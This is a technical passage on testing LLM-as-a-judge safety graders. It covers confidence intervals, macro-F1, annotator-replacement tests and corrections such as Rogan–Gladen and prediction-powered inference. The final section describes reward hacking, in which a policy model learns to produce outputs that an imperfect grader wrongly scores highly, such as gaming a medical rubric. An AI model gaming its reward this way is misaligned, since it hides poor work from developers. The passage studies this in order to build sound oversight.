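A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true rate in about 95% of samples. The simplest method takes the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For 18 out of 20, that gives 77% to 103%, but a rate can't exceed 100%. The method works badly for small samples and for rates close to 0% or 100%, and gold sets often have both.

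The Wilson interval avoids this problem. It contains every true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, using the standard error that the true rate would imply:

limits = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of labels and *z* is 1.96. For the grader in the example, the interval for sensitivity runs from about 70% to 97%, so the grader could be missing anywhere from about 3% to 30% of unsafe responses. The interval for specificity runs from about 94% to 99%.

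The interval for sensitivity is wide because it depends only on the 20 unsafe responses. If the grader kept catching 90% of them, more labels would narrow it slowly:

| Unsafe responses | Caught | 95% interval for sensitivity | Random labels needed if 10% are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20** | 18 | 70% to 97% | 200 |
| **50** | 45 | 79% to 96% | 500 |
| **100** | 90 | 83% to 94% | 1,000 |
| **200** | 180 | 85% to 93% | 2,000 |

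These calculations assume that each label is a separate piece of evidence, which is why the developer took only one response per prompt. Many published checks have far more labels than independent cases. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), an audit of Google's AI-written search summaries, compared an automated scorer of web pages with people on 174 judgments, all from three search questions. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) included a much larger check, covering 82,500 decisions about whether medical answers met particular criteria, but these came from 250 cases, each answered by 11 models and graded on 30 criteria. A grader's error about one case may recur across hundreds of decisions, so an interval that treated all 82,500 as independent would be much too narrow.

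A confidence interval also doesn't account for wrong labels. To find them, the developer should recheck the six responses on which the grader and the labelers disagreed, along with a random sample of those on which they agreed, without telling the labelers which are which. Rechecking the disagreements alone can raise the grader's score but not lower it, because it misses any responses that the grader and the labelers both got wrong.

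### When the grader makes no mistakes

Suppose a grader makes no errors on 500 random outputs. If its true error rate were *e*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *e*)⁵⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *e* is 0.6%. The result therefore makes error rates above 0.6% implausible, but it doesn't rule out slightly lower ones.

If a grader makes no errors on *n* labeled cases, the upper 95% limit on its error rate is about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 500 cases, the limit is 0.6%, and a grader with that error rate would make about 6,000 mistakes on a million training outputs. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 cases without an error, and a single error among them would raise it to about 0.16%. At error rates this low, the labelers would probably make more mistakes than the grader.

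For sensitivity, *n* is the number of unsafe outputs. Even if the grader had caught all 20 in the example, it could still miss up to about 14% of unsafe outputs.

### Rereading the accuracy table for rule-based rewards

The same arithmetic changes how to read the published accuracies of OpenAI's rule-based rewards. Mu and colleagues used the same grader prompts for training and automatic evaluation. They recognized that errors in one could carry over to the other, but cited the grader's high accuracy on the gold set as reassurance. They published percentages without counts, so the counts below are inferred from those percentages.

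The smallest grader was 2.85% accurate on threatening language, which is consistent with 7 correct answers out of 246. The next smallest was 97.61% accurate, which is consistent with 245 out of 251. The first grader probably always answered "yes" and the second always "no", in which case only six or seven of about 250 completions contained a threat.

The largest grader's 99.60% accuracy fits one mistake in 250. If that mistake was a missed threat, the grader caught five of six threats, and the 95% interval for its sensitivity is about 44% to 97%. If it was a false alarm, the grader caught all six, and the interval is about 61% to 100%. Insulting language may be even rarer, since the smallest grader's 2.03% fits 5 out of 246, which suggests five insults. The largest grader's 99.20% accuracy on insults fits two mistakes in 250. If both were missed insults, it caught three of the five, a sensitivity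 of 60%.

The published standard errors also appear to be too small for some propositions. "Prescribes solutions" applies only to soft refusals, which make up 118 of the 518 completions. The largest grader's accuracy on it, 86.21%, fits 100 correct answers out of 116. Its accuracies on the three other propositions that apply only to soft refusals also match whole numbers out of 116. With 116 answers, the standard error is:

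√(0.862 × 0.138 / 116) = 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points

Mu and colleagues' table gives a standard error of 1.5 points for 100 out of 116, which matches a sample size of 518 rather than 116. They probably used the size of the whole gold set for every proposition. The 95% Wilson interval for 100 out of 116 runs from about 79% to 91%, whereas an interval based on the printed standard error runs from about 83% to 89%.

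The accuracy table also doesn't cover the automatic labeler that decided, during training, whether each prompt called for compliance, a hard refusal or a soft refusal. That decision came before the grader judged any proposition, and it determined which rules applied. Human labels matched 85% of the labeler's "comply" labels, 90% of its hard refusals and 96% of its soft refusals. Some of the disagreements were probably human mistakes. But where the labeler was wrong, the reward would favor the wrong kind of response even if the grader judged every proposition correctly.

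### What macro-F1 adds

High accuracy can hide a useless grader when unsafe outputs are rare, so many researchers report macro-F1, which gives the rare and common labels equal weight. It starts with an F1 score for each label:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

For the label "unsafe", a true positive is an unsafe response that the grader flags, a false positive is a false alarm and a false negative is a miss. For the label "safe", the roles of the two errors are reversed. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores:

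| | Grader in the example | Grader that never flags |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | 0.970 | 0.900 |
| **F1 for "unsafe"** | 36 / (36 + 4 + 2) = 0.857 | 0 |
| **F1 for "safe"** | 352 / (352 + 2 + 4) = 0.983 | 360 / (360 + 20 + 0) = 0.947 |
| **Macro-F1** | 0.920 | 0.474 |

The difference is seven points in accuracy but almost 45 points in macro-F1. On threatening language, a grader that always answered "no" would have an accuracy of 97.6% but a macro-F1 of about 0.49.

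Macro-F1 has its own weakness, because it depends on how common each label is. If the share of unsafe responses in the test traffic drops from 10% to 1%, the same grader's macro-F1 falls from 0.92 to about 0.71, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. This happens because the grader now raises more than two false alarms for every unsafe response it catches. Macro-F1 scores from different datasets are therefore hard to compare, and a developer who reports one should also report sensitivity and specificity.

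A combined score also doesn't show whether the grader is too strict or too lenient. Agnoli and colleagues used a model called HallOumi to judge whether cited web pages supported the statements in Google's summaries. On 100 statements that people also checked, HallOumi's judgments matched theirs 81% of the time. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, the people found support and HallOumi didn't, so it probably overestimated how many statements were unsupported. A grader with this fault, used as a training reward, would penalize many well-supported statements.

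A grader's errors can also be hard to see when it is tested on a well-behaved model. Mu and colleagues used several automatic tools to assess responses to unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public set of chatbot conversations. For the model trained with rule-based rewards, their own grader rated 96.0% of responses free of disallowed content, and Meta's Llama Guard 2 rated 95.2% safe. For a model trained only to be helpful, the figures were 69.3% and 85.7%. The two tools may define unsafe content differently, but the difference became obvious only when there was plenty of unsafe content to judge. A gold set drawn entirely from a well-trained model could therefore hide a large difference between graders.

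### Setting a fixed threshold

A developer can require the grader to reach a fixed level of accuracy or to do about as well as a person. Either way, the developer should set this bar before testing the grader, since it is easy to find reasons to accept a score after seeing it.

A fixed minimum should apply to the lower limit of the confidence interval, not to the measured score. Suppose the developer requires at least 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The example grader passes on specificity, where the lower limit is 94%. It fails on sensitivity, because a lower limit of 70% doesn't rule out a true rate below 80%. The grader may well be good enough, but 20 unsafe responses are too few to show it.

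If the grader's true sensitivity is 90%, the developer needs roughly 110 unsafe responses for an 80% chance of showing that it exceeds a threshold of 80%. The number rises quickly as the threshold approaches the true sensitivity. If the threshold is also 90%, no number of labels will reliably show that the grader exceeds it.

The required accuracy should depend on how the grader's mistakes would affect training. In the earlier example of safe-completion rewards, the developer would need evidence of at least 90% sensitivity to detailed unsafe instructions if the policy model's only alternative was a bare refusal. If the model could give a helpful safe answer instead, 40% would be enough to keep the unsafe instructions from earning more reward than the safe answer.

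### Requiring the grader to match people

A fixed threshold is hard to justify when people often disagree about the right answer, as the clinicians who reviewed GPT-5's responses did. Researchers often check instead whether the grader agrees with people as much as people agree with one another.

OpenAI's HealthBench is the largest example here. Physicians gave 60,896 yes-or-no grades on 29,511 responses, using 34 criteria. GPT-4.1, the benchmark's grader, had a macro-F1 of 0.709 against the physicians' grades. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the comparison on a random sample of 3,000 examples and got 0.707. Physicians scored 0.681 against one another.

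With so many grades, chance is unlikely to explain much of GPT-4.1's score. But 0.681 is a low threshold, since physicians disagreed on more than a fifth of the cases. Passing it suggests that GPT-4.1 could serve as one more physician grader on these criteria, which is a weaker claim than saying its verdicts are usually right. The check also covered only 34 criteria. Agnoli and colleagues then applied the grader to 41,180 criteria written for individual questions, and its accuracy on those may be higher or lower.

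*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a much smaller but more careful check. It covered one model's responses to 159 laboratory cases, three for each of 53 conditions. Three senior physicians who had not helped write the criteria judged whether each response met them, without seeing the grader's verdicts or one another's. Their majority votes produced 1,296 labels.

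The grader had a macro-F1 of 0.930 against those labels, with a 95% interval of 0.915 to 0.945. Zhao and colleagues calculated the interval by resampling whole cases, since each case contributed several judgments. The physicians averaged 0.904 when each was compared with the other two, with a fourth physician settling any disagreement between those two. No physician was scored against a standard that included their own judgment, unlike in the JHealthBench-L comparison described earlier.

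Their rule accepted the grader if its macro-F1 was no lower than the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% interval included the physicians' average. The grader passed easily because it scored above the physicians' average. But the second condition is too lenient for general use, because it is easier to meet with fewer labels. A developer who labeled only 20 cases would get a wide interval, which would probably include the physicians' average even if the grader was clearly worse.

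This could matter for safety when the grader checks for critical errors, such as altering a patient's test results or misusing a diagnostic threshold. The grader scored 0.906 at detecting these errors, with an interval of 0.825 to 0.970, while the physicians averaged 0.930. Critical-error detection was the only one of six stages of reasoning on which the grader scored below the physicians. Zhao and colleagues applied their rule to the overall score, but the grader would have passed on this stage too, because the interval includes 0.930. The interval is also consistent with a grader ten points worse than the physicians.

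The check covered only DeepSeek-V4-Pro's responses, although Zhao and colleagues used the grader to score ten models. They also caution that agreement with physicians doesn't rule out biases that the grader shares with the models it grades. The same limit applies to every comparison with people. Different physicians tend to make different mistakes, so a panel's majority vote can correct some of them. But a grader that misapplies a rule may make the same mistake on every similar output, so its errors can push training consistently in one direction even if its error rate is no higher than a person's.

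### The alternative annotator test

A better rule rejects the grader unless there is enough evidence that it is accurate, so a small sample makes it harder to pass. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a test of this kind for deciding whether a model can replace human labelers. It requires at least three people to label a random sample of the same outputs.

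The researcher leaves out one person at a time and checks, for each output, whether that person or the grader agrees more closely with the remaining people. Suppose three people label 100 outputs and the researcher leaves out the first person. That person and the grader tie on 80 outputs, the person does better on 12, and the grader on 8. Counting ties for both, the person does at least as well on 92% of outputs and the grader on 88%, a difference of four percentage points.

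Because graders are cheaper than people, the test allows the grader to be worse by a margin, ε. Calderon and colleagues used an ε of 0.2 when the people were experts, 0.15 for skilled labelers and 0.1 for crowd workers. The researcher uses a t-test to check whether the true difference is below the margin:

t = (average difference − ε) / standard error

In this example, the standard error is about 0.045. With an ε of 0.2, *t* is about −3.6, which is strong evidence that the grader is within the margin. With an ε of 0.1, *t* is about −1.3, which is too weak to show this. The researcher repeats the test for each person, adjusts for having run several tests, and accepts the grader if it passes for at least half of them.

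Calderon and colleagues found that graders good enough to pass with an ε of 0.2 usually needed fewer than 100 outputs to do so, and in half the cases fewer than 50. With an ε of 0.1, they typically needed 100 to 150. On nine of ten datasets, at least one model passed with some style of prompt. Calderon and colleagues also warn that a researcher could make the test easy by choosing weak labelers, so they recommend always reporting how well the labelers agreed with one another.

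The ordinary version of this test can pass a grader that never detects a rare behavior. Suppose that two of 100 outputs contain a threat, all three people label every output correctly, and the grader labels every output as containing no threat. The grader does as well as each person on 98 outputs and worse on two, a difference of two percentage points, so it passes easily, even with an ε of 0.1. Calderon and colleagues offer a modification for imbalanced labels, and a developer testing a safety grader should use it or a different test.

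*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a successor that handles this case better and doesn't require the same people to label every output. Each output needs at least three human labels. The test repeatedly draws a random sample of outputs with three labels each, measures agreement among the labels, replaces one label per output with the grader's, and measures agreement again. The grader passes if the evidence shows that replacing a person increases disagreement by less than 10%.

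The agreement measure corrects for chance, as kappa does, so rare labels count more. In the example with two threats, agreement among the three people is a perfect 1. Replacing one of them with the grader that always outputs "no" lowers agreement to about 0.5, so the grader fails.

Omar and colleagues tested the method on simulated labels with known right answers. It accepted 88% of the graders that were more accurate than the simulated people when given 100 outputs, and 98% when given 200. It accepted fewer than 5% of the less accurate graders. These simulations used four possible labels, and yes-or-no labels require more outputs. The researchers could check the method's verdicts against known answers for one real dataset, a set of images. The method accepted eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

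Across 20 real datasets and 18 models, graders given step-by-step prompts passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. Counting each model's best result from up to five prompting methods raised that to 95, though some of the increase may be luck. On DICES-350, a set of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, replacing a person with a model lowered average agreement for 10 of 11 models. Agreement among the people themselves was only 0.20, the lowest level at which Omar and colleagues recommend using the test. When that agreement is below 0.1, even a grader that answers at random can pass.

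### How many labels each check needs

The number of outputs in a check can be misleading, because several people may judge each output on several criteria. A small medical check by Yan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LiveMedBench*, covered 50 cases, but these involved 292 criteria and two physicians. The table compares the checks by the number of individual human judgments:

| Check | Outputs or cases | People per output | Human judgments |
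|---|---|---|---|
| **Calderon and colleagues, ε of 0.2** | 50 to 100 | 3 | 150 to 300 |
| **Calderon and colleagues, ε of 0.1** | 100 to 150 | 3 | 300 to 450 |
| **Omar and colleagues** | about 100 | 3 | about 300 |
| **Yan and colleagues** | 50 | 2 | 584 |
| **Zhao and colleagues** | 159 | 3 | 3,888 |
| **HealthBench** | 29,511 | about 2 | 60,896 |

The first three rows are for a single question about each output. A grader with 21 propositions needs a separate test for each. The same outputs can be used in every test, but people must answer 21 questions about each output. A large total can also include few labels for some parts of a check. In LiveMedBench as a whole, accuracy and completeness make up about three-quarters of the criteria. If the 292 criteria followed the same pattern, only about 70 covered safety, communication and awareness of context combined.

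A few hundred judgments are therefore enough to test whether a grader can stand in for a typical labeler on an ordinary question, but often too few to measure its sensitivity to unsafe outputs. In the running example, 100 random responses would contain about ten unsafe ones. Even if the grader passed Omar and colleagues' test on those responses, the developer would still know little about how often it misses a violation.

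To reach 110 unsafe responses, the developer needs about 90 more, which would mean labeling around 900 more random responses. If half the responses to the most provocative prompts are unsafe, about 180 labels from those prompts would be enough. But the estimate would apply only to such prompts, where violations may be more blatant and easier to catch than in ordinary conversations. The developer should decide in advance how many extra labels to collect. Checking the interval after every batch and stopping as soon as the grader passes would give a poor grader many chances to pass by luck.

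## Correcting reported results for the grader's errors

In the running example, the grader's estimated sensitivity on the held-out labels is 90% and its specificity is 97.8%. If the developer runs this grader on 100,000 outputs from ordinary use and it flags 5,000, the true unsafe rate is probably not 5%, because some flags are false alarms and some unsafe outputs are not flagged. A few hundred human labels are enough to correct the figure, but the corrected figure may still be very uncertain when violations are rare.

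### The Rogan–Gladen correction

A grader flags unsafe outputs at a rate equal to its sensitivity, and safe outputs at a rate of 1 minus its specificity. If *r* is the true unsafe rate, the two kinds of flag add up to:

flagged rate = r × sensitivity + (1 − r) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain *r* gives:

flagged rate = r × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

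Solving for *r* gives the formula that Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening tests:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.05 + 0.978 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.978 − 1), or about 3.2%. The 100,000 outputs would include about 3,165 unsafe ones. The grader would catch about 2,850 of them and raise about 2,150 false alarms, which together make up the 5,000 flags.

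The correction lowers the figure here because false alarms outnumber misses. Lee and colleagues show that a raw rate is too high when the true rate is below a certain point and too low when the true rate is above it. For this grader, that point is about 18%.

The calculation treats the grader's error rates as known, but the developer estimated them from 200 labels. The confidence interval for specificity runs from about 94.4% to 99.1%. At 94.4%, false alarms alone would produce more than 5,000 flags, so the formula gives a negative answer and the developer would have to report zero. At 99.1%, the corrected rate is 4.6%. Varying sensitivity across its wide interval, from 70% to 97%, changes the corrected rate only from 4.1% to 2.9%. Specificity matters more because about 97% of the outputs are safe, so a small change in the false-alarm rate affects thousands of them.

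Lee and colleagues give an interval that allows for uncertainty in the flagged rate, sensitivity and specificity. In this example, it runs from zero to about 5.5%. Uncertainty about specificity accounts for about 97% of the variance and the limited number of graded outputs for less than 1%, so grading another million outputs would barely narrow the interval. Narrowing it to about ±1 percentage point would take roughly 1,300 safe labels instead of 180.

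A different mix of labels wouldn't help much. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling a small pilot set, estimating both error rates, and then choosing the mix of safe and unsafe labels that gives the narrowest interval. Here their method gives about nine safe labels for each unsafe one, which is the mix the developer already has.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. It uses labels for a random sample of the outputs that the developer wants to measure:

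estimate = grader's average on all outputs + average of (human label − grader label) on the labeled outputs

Suppose the developer draws 200 of the 100,000 outputs at random. People mark 7 as unsafe (3.5%) and the grader flags 12 (6%). The average difference is −2.5 percentage points, so the estimate is 5% − 2.5% = 2.5%.

A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight, λ, that controls how much the grader counts:

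estimate = human average on the labeled outputs + λ × (grader's average on all outputs − grader's average on the labeled outputs)

A weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a weight of 0 gives the human average alone. The best weight for the grader in the example is about 0.57, which gives 3.5% + 0.57 × (5% − 6%), or 2.9%. The grader flagged a larger share of the sample than of all the outputs, so the sample probably contains slightly too many unsafe outputs, and the method lowers the human average to compensate.

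The Rogan–Gladen correction allows the share of unsafe outputs to differ between the labeled set and the outputs being measured, but it assumes the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. PPI assumes nothing about the grader, but its labels must come from the model and traffic being measured.

The developer's original 200 labels came from provocative prompts. The grader flagged 22 of those responses and people marked 20 as unsafe, a difference of −1 percentage point, so using these labels for PPI would give 4.0%, compared with 3.2% from Rogan–Gladen. Lee and colleagues simulated labeled sets that were unrepresentative in this way by keeping the grader's error rates fixed and varying the share of correct answers. Only Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased among the methods they compared.

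A grader's error rates can differ greatly from one model to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* tested the consequences of estimating these rates once and reusing them. It compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. The grader, Mistral Large, was little better than guessing on Gemma's answers, where its sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 (random guessing gives 1). On Qwen's answers they added up to 1.38.

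| Method | Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Raw grader scores** | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| **Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates** | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| **Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates** | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| **PPI++, separate labels for each model** | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Correcting the raw result with shared error rates made it much worse and still gave a confident answer in the wrong direction. PPI++ got the direction right but overestimated the lead, and its interval excluded the true value.

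A shared correction can mislead even when the grader's error rates look similar for both models. On math questions, the two models' true accuracies were almost equal, and the data were consistent with the grader being equally good on both. Yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Developers who compare two models should therefore label outputs from both. They should do the same for successive versions of one model during training, because the grader's error rates may change between versions.

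### When correction beats the human labels alone

A developer with human labels for 200 randomly chosen items could ignore the grader and report the share labeled unsafe. The table shows how far off each estimate would typically be by chance if the true rate were 3.2% and the grader's measured error rates were exactly right.

| Method, with 200 random labels | Standard error (points) | Human labels needed for the same precision |
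|---|---|---|
| **Human labels alone** | 1.24 | 200 |
| **Rogan–Gladen** | 1.25 | about 200 |
| **PPI** | 1.11 | about 250 |
| **PPI++ with the best weight** | 0.88 | about 400 |

The Rogan–Gladen correction provides no improvement here, even with 100,000 free verdicts from a fairly accurate grader. Its advantage is that it can use labels from a different mix of outputs than the one being evaluated.

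The three corrections rank in the same order beyond this example. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect grader that does better than chance. They also proved that, for yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any standard method can be. Rogan–Gladen is least precise with weak graders, because it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is then close to zero. In simulations with a grader that was right 60% of the time, Rogan–Gladen's intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

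Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two AI answers. They estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rivals, with 41 to 49 human labels per comparison. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide with Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 with PPI, and 27 to 30 with PPI++. A standard interval from the same human labels alone would be about 23 to 26 points wide. PPI++ therefore gave the narrowest intervals of the three corrections, but it doesn't appear to have improved on counting the human votes.

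Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan–Gladen correction beats using human labels alone. The correction helps most when the true rate is 50%, but even then, if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85%. By the same formula, both must be at least about 97% when the true rate is 3%. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough. The small model GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, which they describe as an easier task.

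PPI++ can do worse than human labels alone, because the developer has to estimate the grader's weight from those same few labels, and a bad estimate adds error. With the ideal weight it would never do worse, because a useless grader would get a weight of zero. *No Free Lunch* (2025) showed that, for normally distributed scores, PPI++ always does worse than the labels alone if the grader's scores have no correlation with the human ones, and otherwise helps only above a minimum number of labels.

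Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, turned this into practical advice and a free software package, evalstats. The key quantity is ρ², the squared correlation between human and grader labels, which is 0 for a useless grader and 1 for a perfect one. In Arawjo's simulations, a grader with a ρ² of 0.4 made each human label as informative as about 1.5 labels without the grader, while a grader with a ρ² below 0.2 was rarely worth using. The package gives no corrected results with fewer than 15 human labels, and Arawjo recommends at least 30 for each model or prompt being compared. These minimums suit quality ratings much better than rare violations, because if 3% of outputs are unsafe, a random sample of 30 will contain about one unsafe output.

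Arawjo also warns that high agreement between the grader and people is not a good reason to skip the correction. In one constructed example, a developer tests a new prompt that makes answers shorter and better, using a grader that favors long ones. The raw scores show no improvement. With 15 human-labeled answers from each version, PPI estimates a gain of 1.43 points on a 25-point scale, close to the true gain of 1.5. Agreement between the grader and people was 0.83, where 1 is perfect, so an agreement check alone would not have revealed the problem.

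When the grader matches every human label in a small sample, PPI makes no correction and computes results as if the grader were flawless. For yes-or-no labels, Arawjo suggests adding one invented miss and one invented false alarm to the labeled set and disclosing that they were added.

### Why correction can at most halve the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that if a grader is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, correction can at best halve the number of human labels needed. The proof has two steps. They first used the Cramér–Rao bound, a general limit on the precision of unbiased estimates, to show that no unbiased method can beat PPI with the best weight. The most that this can multiply the value of the human labels is:

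1 / (1 − ρ²)

The number of graded outputs doesn't appear in this formula, so even unlimited grading can't raise the limit.

They then showed that ρ² is at most one half when the grader makes at least as many mistakes as the model, so the limit is 1 / (1 − 0.5), or 2.

A small example explains the second step. Suppose 30 of a model's 1,000 outputs are unsafe, and the grader makes at least 30 mistakes. If it catches 25 of the unsafe outputs, five of its mistakes are misses, so at least 25 are false alarms. The same reasoning works for any number of catches, so at least half the grader's flags are always wrong. For yes-or-no labels:

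ρ² = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × (unsafe share of flagged outputs − unsafe share of unflagged outputs)

For any grader that does better than chance, the first bracket is at most 1 and the second is at most one half, so their product is at most one half.

The limit depends on several conditions:

- The human labels and the grader's verdicts are both yes-or-no.
- The labels cover a random sample of outputs from the model under test.
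- The method is unbiased and doesn't use the content of the prompts.
- The grader agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the model itself gives a good output.

The last condition is easy to meet in a safety test, where a good output is a safe one. If 99.9% of a model's outputs are safe, a grader that makes one mistake in 1,000 is no more accurate than the model, so the limit applies. Correction therefore saves the least when violations are rare, which is also when human labels are most expensive to collect.

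The grader in the running example is just accurate enough that the limit doesn't apply, with about 2,470 mistakes per 100,000 outputs compared with the model's 3,165. Dorner and colleagues also proved a version for graders that are somewhat better than the model. If the grader makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, the maximum gain is 2/ε, or about 2.6 here. The actual gain is just under 2, as the table for 200 labels shows.

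High agreement between a grader and people doesn't guarantee that the developer will need fewer human labels. If 3% of outputs are unsafe, a grader that flagged a random 3% would agree with people 94% of the time and report the right overall rate. But its flags would contain no information about which outputs are unsafe, so the developer would need as many human labels as without the grader.

Dorner and colleagues also estimated the possible savings on two benchmarks, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and a set of chatbot conversations. With yes-or-no verdicts, the multiplier exceeded two only when the leading models of the time graded a much weaker one. Replacing the verdicts with the grader's probabilities helped a little. The team proved a similar limit for PPI with probabilities, but not for every unbiased method.

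### Getting more from the same labels

One way around the limit is to sample flagged and unflagged outputs separately for people to label, then weight the results, as in the earlier example with 300 labels. Labeling in proportion would mean 10 flagged and 190 unflagged outputs. This gives a standard error of 0.88 points, the same as PPI++ with the best weight, but the developer doesn't have to estimate that weight.

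Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) found the same overlap on real data in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*. They used three sets of human preferences and 19 question-answering systems whose answers people had checked against the cited evidence. They sorted the outputs into ten groups by the grader's score and sampled from each group in proportion to its size. With a quarter of the outputs labeled, the best correction they tested reduced the mean squared error by only a further 1% to 5.3%, because sorting by score had already used most of the information the correction would have added.

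Sampling some groups more heavily can help much more. If the developer labeled 60 flagged outputs and 140 unflagged ones, the standard error would fall to about 0.56 points, the same as from labeling nearly 1,000 random outputs. But only about 1 in 300 unflagged outputs is unsafe, so the 140 have a 63% chance of including none. The developer would then see no misses and calculate an interval that is far too narrow. By the rule of three, the unflagged group could still contain about 2,000 unsafe outputs.

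Liu and colleagues found that, in practice, unequal sampling sometimes increased the error because people's judgments varied in groups where the grader seemed confident. They also tried using a first batch of labels to choose which examples to label next. A cautious version of this method improved on sampling based on scores alone for 17 of 19 question-answering systems, but for only one of eight preference tests. Even for the 19 systems, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. They recommend starting with proportional sampling within score groups.

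When failures are very rare, even a good sampling plan may find none. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) groups outputs by score and samples likely errors more heavily within each group, but this still depends on scores that help identify errors. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) instead labels a single batch of 1,024 outputs at a setting chosen by an unlabeled search, then estimates the target model's failure rate. Its estimates matched direct counts down to a few failures per 100,000 outputs. Labeling 1,024 outputs taken directly from the target models usually found no failures.

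Another way around the limit is to accept a small bias to reduce random error. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the failure rate and the grader's error rates together, but restrict the error rates to a range that the human labels make plausible. This prevents a few odd labels from producing an extreme correction. The mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with comparable methods. A version that also grouped outputs by the grader's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative, although a 30% reduction in squared error lowers the typical error by only about 16%. The gains were largest with few labels.

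*DIAL* (2026) applies a similar idea to ranking. Cai, Fan and colleagues collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 AI graders, showing each pair of answers in both orders so they could remove any preference for the answer shown first. They used the graders' shared ranking as a starting point and adjusted it with human comparisons. The shared ranking helps when votes are scarce, because adjusting its strength requires estimating only one number, while ranking 21 models from human votes alone requires estimating 20 differences. But if people's preferences differ from the shared ranking, more votes don't remove that error, and eventually a ranking from human votes alone is more accurate. DIAL therefore gives the graders less weight as human evidence against them accumulates.

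### Why a corrected average doesn't correct the rewards

These methods estimate an average after the grader has finished, whereas reinforcement learning uses the grader's verdict on each output. In the example, the corrected rate implies about 2,150 false alarms and about 320 misses, but it doesn't show which outputs they are.

Applying the correction to the rewards wouldn't solve this. Subtracting the average error from every reward leaves the differences between outputs unchanged, so the policy model learns the same preferences. The developer could instead replace each verdict with the estimated chance that the output is unsafe, which is about 57% for a flagged output and 0.3% for an unflagged one. This would shrink the penalty for a flag, but the 320 missed violations would still receive the same safety reward as the 94,700 unflagged safe outputs. To reward them differently, the developer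 needs a grader that can tell them apart or a person to read them.

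## Keeping the check valid while training pushes against the grader

The grader's mistakes on individual outputs go into the rewards, so the policy model learns to produce more of the outputs that the grader mistakenly scores highly. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the developer meant to reward. A gold set labeled before training can miss it entirely, because the policy model may not have produced any such outputs yet.

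### How a 1% error can take over

Suppose a grader scores outputs from 0 to 1. Of the policy model's ordinary outputs, 99% are mediocre, and the grader correctly gives them 0.5. The other 1% are worthless, but the grader gives them 1. This grader is 99% accurate on a random gold set.

Training often includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, use a known formula for the model that best balances the reward against this penalty. It makes the new probability of each output proportional to:

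original probability × e^(reward / β)

β is the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β lets the model change more. When β is 0.1, the odds of a worthless output grow by a factor of e⁵ (about 148), from 1:99 to 148:99.

| | Worthless outputs | Average score from the grader | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 1% | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| **β = 0.5** | 2.7% | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| **β = 0.2** | 11% | 0.55 | 0.45 |
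| **β = 0.1** | 60% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| **β = 0.05** | 99.6% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The grader is the same in every row and would still score 99% on the original gold set, but at a β of 0.1 it correctly grades only 40% of what the policy model now writes. Training causes this drop by changing the kind of outputs that reach the grader, which is called a distribution shift.

The worthless outputs take over because they score higher than the honest ones. If both scored 0.5, the formula would leave their shares unchanged. In practice, exploiting a grader's mistake can also spread because it is easier than writing a good answer. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a medical rubric that gives as much credit for a reminder to drink water as for a correct decision about urgency. The model can produce the reminder almost every time but often gets the decision wrong.

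A stronger penalty limits both the damage and what the model can learn. In the medical experiments of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, raising the penalty restored answer quality only once it had stopped the model from learning.

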